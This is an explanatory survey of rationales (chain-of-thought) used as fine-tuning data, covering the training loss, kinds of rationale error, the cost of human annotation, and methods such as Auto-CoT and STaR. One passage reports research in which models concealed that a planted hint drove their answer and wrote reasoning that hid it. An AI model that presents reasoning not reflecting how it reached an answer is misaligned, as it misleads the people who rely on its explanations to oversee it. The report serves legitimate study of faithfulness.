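# Model-generated and human-written rationales as fine-tuning data: quality, hallucination and effects on the trained model

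## Rationales, fine-tuning and the ways a rationale can be wrong

A rationale is a written chain of reasoning that leads from a question to an answer, such as the working a pupil shows for a sum or the steps a language model writes before it answers. Researchers also call it a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines rationales as free-text reasoning steps that people or language models produce when solving problems.

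Developers train existing models further on questions paired with rationales, or worked solutions, hoping that the models will reason better on new questions. People write few rationales because the work is slow and often needs an expert, so most now come from other models. Some of these model-generated rationales contain invented facts or steps that do not follow. Much of the research on the subject tests the assumption that a model learns best from the most correct rationales.

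### How fine-tuning works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process on the longer text.

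A model acquires this ability in pretraining, when it practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a question $x$ and a target text $y$, which in this case is a rationale followed by an answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

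$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $n$ is the target's length. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. A token adds little to the loss if the model gave it a high probability. If the target continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", that token adds 0.82 (in natural logarithms), while "that" would add 2.53.

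The question's tokens usually add nothing to the loss. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that developers mask them so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users ask. Most of the terms in the loss therefore come from the rationale. If the reasoning is 200 tokens long and the answer is three, the reasoning contributes more than 98% of the terms.

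No term in the formula depends on whether a statement is true. Jurafsky and Martin note that training by prediction in general has no way to enforce that the text a model generates is correct. A false step in a rationale is a training target just as a true one is, and it can even change the model more. Suppose a model, asked how many pairs can be drawn from three things, gives the token "3" a probability of 0.9 and "6" a probability of 0.02. A target with the correct "3" adds 0.11 to the loss and changes the model very little, while a target with the incorrect "6" adds 3.9 and pushes the model more strongly towards the wrong answer.

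An error in a rationale also affects training on the steps that follow it. During training, the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens rather than from its own output. It is therefore trained to continue from the false step and, if the rationale still reaches the right answer, to give that answer after reasoning that does not support it.

Developers can reduce this effect. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training on solutions that contain a wrong first attempt, a critique and a revision. The method keeps the wrong attempt in the context but excludes its tokens from the loss, so the model learns to criticise and repair the mistake without learning to make it. This requires knowing which attempt was wrong. Each bad example is also only one among thousands, most of which may have the opposite effect, so the formula alone is not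 enough to determine how much damage a given share of errors does. The RLHF Book adds that later stages of training can undo some of the noise in fine-tuning data.

The same probabilities yield a measure of how familiar a text is to a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(\frac{L}{n}\right) = p(y \mid x)^{-1/n}$$

A two-token text whose tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each position. Low perplexity means that the text resembles what the model would have written. A common misconception in familiar wording can have very low perplexity, so a low value is not evidence that the text is true. Jurafsky and Martin also warn against comparing the perplexities of models that split text into tokens differently.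 It is safer to compare several texts under one model, such as a person's and a machine's solutions to the same problem.

### Who writes the rationales

Human-written rationales come from crowd workers or experts. Model-generated rationales come either from the student, which is the model being trained, or from a teacher, which is another, usually stronger model. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. When the student generates its own rationales, as in STaR (2022), developers select which ones to train on.

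Who wrote a rationale affects its perplexity for the student model as well as its correctness. A student's own rationales tend to have low perplexity for it because it generated them by sampling probable tokens. Human solutions tend to have higher perplexity. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that they may be concise or differ in style from the way a model reasons, and that training on them can then lead to superficial imitation or memorisation, a risk it considers greatest for small models. When a human solution skips a step that any mathematician would fill in without thinking, the student has to reproduce what follows without having seen how to get there.

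Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* that early datasets relied on human annotators, which severely limited how many rationales existed. In 2022 researchers showed that large models could produce usable step-by-step reasoning on request, which largely ended the shortage. Zhu and colleagues, for example, wanted 20,000 rationales for each of 18 datasets and judged human annotation at that scale too costly, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write the rationales and kept those that led to correct answers. Fine-tuning in general also moved from human-written to synthetic data. According to the RLHF Book, human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results available soon after the release of ChatGPT, but some years later large synthetic datasets worked best on most tasks.

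Older rationales are usually short solutions that set out the steps. More recent ones include the long exploratory traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which try an approach, check it, abandon it and start again. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the now common practice of fine-tuning smaller models on such traces, and lists s1K, Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts among the datasets built for it. A wrong line in a short solution is usually a defect in the argument, but in a long trace it may be an attempt that the model later rejects. An auditor has to decide whether to count such a line as an error, though the ordinary loss includes it either way.

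### Four defects

The most obvious defect is a false fact. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) give the example of a rationale that gives the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace as Chicago, although the document supplied with the question gives it as New York. They say such a rationale lacks groundedness, which they measure against the material in the question. Groundedness differs from truth. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging single steps, counts any claim that the supplied passages do not support as a violation, including claims the model brought in from outside knowledge, some of which will be true.

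An invalid or miscalculated step starts from acceptable premises and draws a wrong conclusion from them. Zhu and colleagues report an example from a fine-tuned model that was asked who fills the blank in "Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because _ wakes up late". The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. The inference is backwards, although the rationale gets no fact about the world wrong.

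The same sentence can be either kind of error. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The claim is ungrounded if the question states that he died in 1955, and a faulty inference if the earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Because "hallucination" sometimes covers both kinds of error and sometimes only claims without support in the source, two audits of the same dataset could report quite different hallucination rates even if their judgments of every sentence matched.

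A rationale can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. Its errors may cancel out, or the model may guess the answer directly from the question and write invalid steps leading to it. Such a rationale is a false positive under the usual answer filter, which keeps a generated rationale if its final answer matches the known one.

Lastly, a rationale can misrepresent how its author reached the answer. Researchers call such a rationale unfaithful. It may be a justification written afterwards, even if every statement in it is true and every inference is sound.

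### One problem, three solutions

A counting problem shows how these defects interact with the answer filter. A student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. How many combinations are possible?

English fills one of the four places, which leaves three. If the student takes both Algebra and Geometry, there are 3 ways to fill the last place: History, Art or Latin. If the student takes Algebra but not Geometry, there are 3 ways to choose two of those three subjects. There are another 3 ways if the student takes Geometry but not Algebra, so the total is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Subtraction gives the same answer, because there are 10 ways to choose three of the five remaining courses, and removing the one choice without mathematics (History, Art and Latin) leaves 9.

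*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes two solutions to this problem by Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google. The table shows them beside the correct count.

| | Sound count | Confused count | Sound method with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening case | Algebra and Geometry: 3 | Algebra and Geometry: 3 | Algebra and Geometry: 3 |
| Next case | Algebra without Geometry: 3 | Algebra "and another math course": 3 | Algebra without Geometry: 6 |
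| Last case | Geometry without Algebra: 3 | Geometry "and another math course": 3 | Geometry without Algebra: 6 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Answer filter | keeps it | keeps it | discards it |

The only "other" mathematics course in the confused count is the one that the opening case already included. The solution therefore counts the same three programmes three times and omits the six that contain only one mathematics course. The total is still correct because the six repeat counts make up for the six omitted programmes.

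The solution that reaches 15 divides the problem correctly. Its only mistake, repeated in both of the later cases, is to give 6 as the number of ways to choose two subjects from three. The right number is 3; counting History-then-Art and Art-then-History separately gives 6. Replacing 6 with 3 would make the whole solution correct, whereas no change of figures would fix the confused count.

The answer filter thus keeps the solution with the broken plan and discards the one with the good plan. Counting wrong steps does not help much. Each solution has two faulty cases, and a strict marker would also fault the total of 15, so the solution with the better reasoning could have the higher step error rate.

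### Truth and faithfulness

A reader can check those solutions by counting, without knowing anything about the model that wrote them. Judging faithfulness takes other evidence, because it depends on how the text relates to the computation behind it. Chandra and colleagues attribute the 9 in the confused count to chance. But a model that had seen the problem before might have recalled the 9 and produced three threes to fit it, and the text would read the same.

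Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful rationales from valid ones in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A faithful rationale reflects the information that the model relied on, and a valid one is a sound line of reasoning. They add that a faithful rationale can still be incorrect. Their test for faithfulness is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps are weak evidence about the model's computation.

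Conversely, a rationale can look sound but hide how the model reached its answer, as researchers have found by planting an answer in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an example in which a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4. In related tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also sometimes make a mistake in the written steps but correct it internally, so they give the right answer even though the written steps don't lead to it.

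A correct answer is also weak evidence that a rationale is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and answer correctness across the models and datasets it tested.

Developers often show a teacher model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. *Why2Speak* (2026) calls such rationales post hoc by construction, and its training method excludes them for that reason. Yet the mathematics in a post hoc rationale may be flawless, and a student model could learn good mathematics from it. Human solutions are often post hoc too, since a textbook proof rarely records the order in which its author found the steps. Even a perfectly faithful rationale describes the teacher's computation, and the student is a different network, so researchers have to test whether the student's own rationales are faithful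 after training.

### What each kind of study can establish

Records of human annotation show what rationales cost and how often trained annotators disagree about them, but not whether the expense improves the model. Audits of generated data count the errors that remain after filtering. These counts depend on how the auditors define an error and how reliable the marker is, which is often another model. Even if an audit establishes that a tenth of the steps in a dataset are wrong, it does not show how those steps affect a student model trained on them.

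Researchers test that effect directly in controlled experiments, fine-tuning copies of one model on different rationales and comparing the results. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with and without rationales and found that accuracy was lower with them on 11 of 18 tasks. When they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of equal length, the harm disappeared, so it had come from the content of the rationales and not from the extra text. Comparisons between human and machine rationales are harder to interpret because the two can differ in correctness, length, wording and perplexity all at once.

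Most of these experiments score only final answers, so a student that had learned to reproduce the confused count would get full marks on the course problem. Chandra and colleagues say that checking the reasoning in every output by hand was not practical. Audits of trained models do examine the steps the student writes after fine-tuning. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever the subject allows them, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and regard a judge working from a rubric as weaker evidence. Mechanical checks suit mathematics and code far better than medicine or history, where a well-ordered argument can contain a false fact.

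## What human-written rationales cost and how good they are

Researchers building a dataset of human-written rationales need people who can solve the problems and explain their reasoning in writing, and others to check the result. The cost depends mostly on how hard the problems are, because almost anyone can write a sentence about why a frisbee is likely to be in the air, but few people can write out the solution to an olympiad problem.

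### How people wrote and checked the datasets

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with rationales. About a third are practice questions for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, which many websites publish with worked answers. For the rest, crowd workers looked at five of these questions, picked one and wrote a similar question with its own answer and rationale. Some workers changed little except the numbers, and some broke the rules by copying problems from the web. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) found that around 30% of AQuA-RAT's test problems had near-duplicates in the training data, so a model could answer some of them by recalling a solution.

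Crowd workers also wrote the explanations in *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). They saw pairs of sentences, each with a label for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained the label. Software rejected explanations that were very short or copied from the sentences, but some workers fell back on templates such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]", and the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten. When the researchers graded a random 1,000 by hand, the error rate was 9.62%. It was 19.55% where the first sentence implied the second, partly because workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of the reasons needed.

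*Explain Yourself!* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used a similar procedure to collect CoS-E, a set of explanations for the answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One worker per question saw the correct answer and explained why it was the best choice. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy after their checks.

For *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) had a private firm annotate the same questions. The annotators had to justify the right answer and rule out the wrong ones. Their explanations, known as ECQA, average 50 words, compared with seven in CoS-E. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA annotator explained what a frisbee is for and added that one can be outside or in a park at any time but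 is on a roof or in a tree only after play. Judges who compared the two datasets on 100 questions preferred ECQA overall 92% of the time. A separate panel gave the refutations of wrong answers full marks in only two-thirds of cases.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) criticised the quality control of AQuA-RAT's solutions and introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems built with freelancers from Upwork and the data company Surge AI. Other workers re-solved every problem, and the researchers repaired or discarded those on which the answers differed. In a further round on a smaller subset, answers still differed on 1.7% of problems. *KisMATH* (2025) found a similar rate by checking cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the stored answer. Of 1,000 test problems, 11 had wrong answers and 9 were ambiguous.

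Both checks compare final answers, so they can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, as the answer filter on generated data can. Cobbe and colleagues say that subtle errors may be more common than 1.7%.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of harder problems from high-school competitions, each with a worked solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of model-generated rationales. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to the MATH problems, and people labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral.

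| Dataset | What people did | Size | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | Wrote variants of exam questions, with rationales | 104,519 problems, including the exam questions | Researchers read a sample from each worker |
| e-SNLI | Explained a given label | 570,000 sentence pairs | Automatic rules; researchers graded 1,000 |
| CoS-E (version 1.11) | Explained a given answer | 10,962 questions | Automatic rules |
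| ECQA | Justified the answer and refuted the alternatives | 10,962 questions | The firm's quality team; random checks by researchers |
| GSM8K | Wrote problems and solutions | 8,500 problems | Other workers re-solved every problem |
| MATH | Solved competition problems | 12,500 problems | Researchers standardised the final answers |
| PRM800K | Labelled steps written by a model | About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions | Entry test; control questions mixed into the work |

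### Why the work is slow

Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 MATH problems and an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and got the other two wrong through arithmetic errors. The students only had to find the answers, while someone writing rationales for training also has to set out each solution so that a reader or a model can follow it.

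Experts often write incomplete rationales because they leave out what seems obvious to them. In one AQuA-RAT problem, two trains running in opposite directions pass a man on a platform in 27 and 17 seconds and pass each other in 23 seconds, and the task is to find the ratio of their speeds. The rationale uses x and y for the speeds and 27x and 17y for the lengths, followed by the equation (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23. It omits the only real idea in the problem, which is that the trains have to cover their combined length at their combined speed, but includes three steps of routine algebra after the equation. To avoid such gaps, Cobbe and colleagues told GSM8K's writers to be as descriptive as possible, which presumably made each solution slower to write.

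People who write rationales usually know the answer before they start. The task gave e-SNLI and CoS-E workers the label or answer. A MATH solution to the equation x² + 2x = i begins by completing the square and doesn't show whether the writer tried anything else. An expert could record failed attempts by writing while solving, but that would take longer and produce a messier text to check.

Lightman and colleagues found that mixing writing with labelling can be awkward. At first, labellers chose among several possible next steps from the model, and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made "frustratingly slow progress", or in bad steps that needed constant attention. The researchers then had the model write a whole solution first, and the labeller stopped at the first wrong step. About 95% of the labels come from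 this later phase.

Checking human-written rationales adds to their cost. If a second worker re-solves the problem, as in GSM8K, the check takes about as long as the original solution did. Reading the existing solution can be quicker, particularly if the reader is allowed to stop at the first mistake, but a correct solution has to be read to the end.

### What experts charge

The dataset papers contain little information about prices. Aggarwal and colleagues mention "proper remuneration" for their annotators but give no figure. Lightman and colleagues say human feedback was so expensive that they used a large model instead of human labellers in their controlled comparisons.

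Job advertisements give a better idea of current rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in October, put the top offer at $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, with $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Few contractors are likely to earn these rates for full days. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, which is less than the physicists' hourly rate.

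The advertisements that PYMNTS describes are for people to help train AI systems, which can include both writing and grading, so they don't show what an hour of writing reasoning costs. Some listings are specifically for evaluation. Beside its listing *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday*, AITraining.jobs showed an opening for evaluating prompts and responses at $40 to $70 an hour. Its *Geophysics Expert* listing offered $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests of AI models. These rates are lower than the headline ones, but two listings in different fields cannot establish that grading pays less than writing. The choice of platform may matter more. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

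### A cost comparison

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 physics rationales. One expert takes an hour to write each rationale and another takes half an hour to review it, both at $170 an hour. Alternatively, a model could generate 1,000 rationales of 8,000 tokens each. Token prices vary between models, so this example assumes a round figure of $10 per million tokens. It ignores platform fees and the cost of finding the questions.

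| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write and review | 1,000 × 1.5 hours × $170 | $255,000 |
| A model writes, nobody reviews | 8 million tokens × $10 per million | $80 |
| A model writes, experts review | 1,000 × 0.5 hours × $170, plus $80 | $85,080 |

The assumed token price hardly affects the comparison. Tokens would have to cost almost $32,000 per million before the unreviewed generated set became as expensive as the human one. If the developer had to discard nine generated rationales for each one kept, the generated set would still cost only $800. Even if writers were paid only $40 an hour, the human set would cost $60,000.

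Expert review makes much more difference to the cost, raising that of the generated set from $80 to about $85,000, a third of the cost of the human-written set. Half an hour per rationale may also be too little, because 8,000 tokens is roughly 6,000 English words, which would take most of that time just to read. Much of the saving therefore depends on having no expert read the rationales, which also lets errors through.

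### How far people agree

Paying for a second opinion helps only if the reviewers can agree on what counts as an error. Before admitting labellers to the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues tested them on 30 questions whose faulty steps the researchers had already marked. Labellers needed only 75% agreement with the researchers to pass, even though the questions were mathematical and they had the correct final answers. The researchers kept testing labellers during the work and removed those whose quality fell too far.

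Annotators find it harder to agree on whether an explanation is useful. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers whether CoS-E and ECQA rationales added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.43 for background knowledge. For giving away the answer, it was 0.26 on ECQA and 0.30 on CoS-E. When members of the research team judged 100 CoS-E rationales on the same two points, their kappas were 0.65 and 0.84. The samples differed, but the gap suggests that much of the crowd workers' disagreement came from unfamiliarity with the criteria.

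Even people who agree on the answer explain it in different words. Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each test pair and compared the third with the other two using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 22.5. One of their models scored 22.4, although only 35% of its explanations were correct in a sample of pairs it had labelled correctly. Similar wording to a human rationale is therefore weak evidence that a generated rationale is good.

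### Rationales that give away the answer

Sun and colleagues also sorted all 1,221 rationales in CoS-E's development set by hand. More than half gave away the answer, and 88% added no background knowledge. For a question about where to find a cheap book, whose correct answer was "discount store", the worker wrote "discount shop retail shop". Another rationale read, in full, "This word is most relevant". In a sample of 120 ECQA rationales, far more (86%) provided background knowledge, but 83% of the sample gave away the answer.

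To test whether such text helps a model, the researchers trained two versions of T5, an early language model from Google, to answer the questions. One was trained on questions alone, while the other's training data also included rationales for a random 5% of the questions. At test time, both received a rationale with every question.

| Rationale shown at test time | Share of CoS-E set | Accuracy, no rationales in training | Accuracy, 5% in training |
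|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background, hides the answer | 4.8% | 40.7% | 59.9% |
| Adds background, gives away the answer | 6.7% | 46.3% | 87.4% |
| Only gives away the answer | 44.8% | 46.8% | 89.0% |
| Does neither | 43.7% | 46.0% | 54.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the top row, where accuracy rose by 47% in relative terms without any leaked answer. That row covers only 59 questions, so the gain is about 11 more correct answers. The baseline is also artificially low because it comes from the version trained on questions alone, without rationales. The unfamiliar text seems to have reduced that version's accuracy, which across the whole set was 57.0% without rationales and 46.1% with them. Even the empty rationales in the bottom row raised accuracy by almost nine points, probably because the other version had been trained on the format. Background knowledge may well have helped, but by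 less than the 47% figure implies.

The versions trained with rationales also came to depend on them, because they had learned to use a supplied explanation rather than to produce one. When the researchers removed the rationales at test time, accuracy was 53.8% after training with 5% of the CoS-E rationales and 48.2% after training with all of them, compared with 57.0% for the version trained on questions alone.

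ECQA's rationales were carefully written but still contained a shortcut. The annotators always explained the correct option before the wrong ones, and a T5 model trained with 5% of these rationales learned to use that order as a clue to the answer. It scored 93.9% when the test rationales kept the order and 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

Human-written rationales have been more clearly useful when models are trained to write them. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM8K's solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give the answer directly. On the harder problems in MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on the solutions improved accuracy by 10% in relative terms, but that their models at the time did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering.

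In 2022 it could still make sense to pay people for rationales despite these faults, because generated ones could be worse. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to write rationales from the CoS-E and ECQA examples and asked people to compare the results with the originals. For ECQA, judges found background knowledge in 63% of the human rationales and 42% of T5's. For CoS-E, the figures were 46% and 38%. Models that received T5's rationales at test time answered between 36% and 47% of questions correctly, which is worse than they would have done with no rationale. T5 was a small model even then, and it had learned to explain from the same crowd-written text, so these results are weak evidence about the rationales that current models write.

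## How model-generated rationales are produced and filtered

Developers prompt a model to generate one or more solutions with rationales for each question, discard some and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Researchers developed most of these steps in 2022 and 2023, and current open pipelines still follow them. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open set of recipes for training reasoning models, generates and filters questions in mathematics, code and science, removes duplicates, samples solutions from a teacher model, and filters the answers with methods that vary by subject. In some methods from 2026, a teacher also corrects the student's own attempts.

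### Prompting a teacher

Fine-tune-CoT, which Ho, Schmid and Yun introduced in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), gives the teacher model no examples. The teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, receives a question followed by "Let's think step by step" and writes a rationale. The words "Therefore, the answer is" then prompt it for an answer. If the answer matches the known one, the question, rationale and answer become a training example for a student model of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters.

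The prompt can instead include demonstrations, often eight, before the question. The teacher imitates their format and usually gets more answers right. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Ho and colleagues cite an accuracy of 93.0% with demonstrations and 78.7% without. But the teacher has to process the demonstrations for every question, which made each rationale about eight times as expensive at the prices of the time. Eight rationales without demonstrations would cost the same as one with them, and at 78.7% accuracy about six would have the right answer. Most of the extra correct rationales would be for questions the teacher usually answers correctly anyway.

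Sampling several rationales per question gives the student different solutions to the same problem. Ho and colleagues' largest student scored 33% on MultiArith when they trained it on one rationale per question and 53% when they generated 64.

A length limit can cut off otherwise good rationales. With a limit of 128 tokens, the teacher model finished only 44% of its rationales for AQuA-RAT, compared with 96% at 2,048 tokens. Rationales longer than about 500 tokens tended to be repetitive or digressive. Developers now face the same problem with much longer reasoning traces.

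### Choosing the demonstrations

A prompt holds only a few demonstrations, so which ones are chosen can matter a great deal. Researchers have mostly compared selection rules by how many questions the prompted model answers correctly. A rule that raises this number lets more rationales through a filter that checks final answers, but the comparison doesn't show that the rationales are sounder or that a student model learns more from them.

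Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, compared randomly chosen demonstrations with ones whose questions were similar to the test question. With human-written demonstrations for AQuA-RAT, GPT-3 answered 39.7% of questions correctly using similar demonstrations and 36.2% using random ones. When GPT-3 had written the demonstrations itself, for MultiArith, similar ones did worse than random ones, at 82.8% against 86.2%.

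The model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and demonstrations drawn from those questions then teach it to repeat the mistake. In one test question, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The correct answer for the remaining potatoes is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The most similar questions were the same problem with other numbers, and in each of them GPT-3 had tried to work out the time for all the potatoes. With these in the prompt, it wrote 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135. With random demonstrations it answered 63, even though one of them contained an unrelated error.

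Without demonstrations, GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong. It still failed on 60 of these when given demonstrations similar to the question, but on only 33 when given random ones. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions into eight clusters by similarity. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 failed on 52.3% of the questions in one cluster, compared with 21.3% overall.

Their method, Auto-CoT, therefore takes one demonstration from each cluster. It starts with the question nearest the cluster's centre and has the model write a rationale. If the question is longer than 60 tokens or the rationale has more than five steps, it moves on to the next nearest question. The procedure doesn't check the answers, but if the mistakes all fall in one cluster, at most one of the eight demonstrations will be wrong. GPT-3 did at least as well with these demonstrations as with hand-written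 ones on all ten datasets, though the gains were often small (47.9% against 46.9% on GSM8K). On MultiArith, accuracy did not fall significantly even when half the demonstrations were wrong.

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, instead chose the examples with the most steps. Their GSM8K demonstrations averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the standard hand-written set, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4%. To rule out the effect of a longer prompt, they also compared eight demonstrations of nine steps each with 24 of three steps each, and found that the number of steps in each example mattered most. This is compatible with Auto-CoT's five-step limit because Fu and colleagues were choosing among rationales that people had written, whereas a model writes Auto-CoT's demonstrations, and long model-written demonstrations are more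 often wrong.

Clustering can miss the harder questions. In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023), most of the GSM8K demonstrations chosen by clustering needed only three or four steps. Demonstrations chosen this way generally did better than hand-made ones but scored 2.6% lower than those chosen by the paper's own automatic method.

Another rule is to have people write rationales for the questions the model is least certain about. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each of up to 1,000 questions and measured uncertainty as the number of distinct answers divided by ten. One of the researchers then wrote rationales for the questions with the highest scores. Entropy, which also accounts for how often each answer occurs, worked about as well. Asking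 the model how confident it was did not work, because it was overconfident.

With GPT-3, accuracy averaged 74.9% over eight datasets, compared with 67.9% for the standard demonstrations. New rationales for randomly chosen questions gave 71.8%, so more than half of the gain came from writing new demonstrations rather than from how the questions were chosen. The rule also misses questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. If all ten samples gave 135 minutes for the potatoes, the question would get the lowest possible uncertainty score.

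### STaR and rationales written from the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model generate its own training data, starting from a few demonstrations and a large set of questions with known answers.

1. Put about ten demonstrations in the prompt.
2. Have the current model write a rationale and an answer for every question.
3. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
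4. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads there.
5. Keep these rationales too if they end in the correct answer, but delete the hint from the training example.
6. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept in steps 3 and 5.
7. Return to step 2 with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without the hints in step 4, the model never trains on the problems it fails, so it eventually stops solving new ones. The hints were most useful in arithmetic, where one round of training raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA they raised final accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. They made little difference on GSM8K (10.1% to 10.7%), where few hinted rationales entered the training data.

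In theory, showing the answer is harmless. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $r$ a rationale, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

This is also the distribution of rationales that pass an answer filter when the model writes without a hint. If the model followed the rule exactly, the hint would reduce the number of discarded attempts without changing the distribution of accepted rationales.

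A real model given a hint does not follow this rule, because it is continuing a text that already contains the answer. It can copy that answer at the end whatever it wrote in between, so the check in step 5 tests very little. When the hint is deleted, the student also trains on a justification of a known answer as if it were a derivation.

Zelikman and colleagues give an example from runs in which they left hints in some of the training data. The question was where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the dataset's answer was "train station". The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." This kind of mismatch is less likely in long addition, because every digit and carry has to fit the total. Even there, they found that mistakes in the working were less likely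 to lead to a wrong answer when the model had seen the hint.

*EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and calls STaR's hinted rationales "backward-reasoned". It also says that training of this kind often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Matching a known answer

The filters differ in what they require and what they miss. The table also includes two methods that change how a model writes the rationale, because developers use them for the same purpose as filters.

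| Method | Needs | Can catch | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | A correct answer to every question | Wrong final answers | Right answers after bad reasoning |
| Majority vote | Several samples per question | Mistakes that vary between samples | Mistakes that most samples share |
| Step verifier | A model trained to judge steps | Invalid or miscalculated steps | Unfamiliar errors, and faults in the overall plan |
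| Comparison with documents | Passages that contain the relevant facts | Unsupported claims | Bad inferences from supported claims |
| Answer-dependent decoding | A known answer and the teacher's token probabilities | Text with no bearing on the answer | False statements that support the answer |
| Repair of a draft | A capable teacher and, usually, a known answer | Errors that the teacher recognises | Errors that the teacher misses or adds |

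Filters can check mathematics by comparing final answers, but many different programs can solve the same coding problem, so a filter can run each program on tests instead. *OpenThoughts* examined tests written by a language model. This saves people from writing them, but the model may write tests that reject correct programs or miss faults in bad ones.

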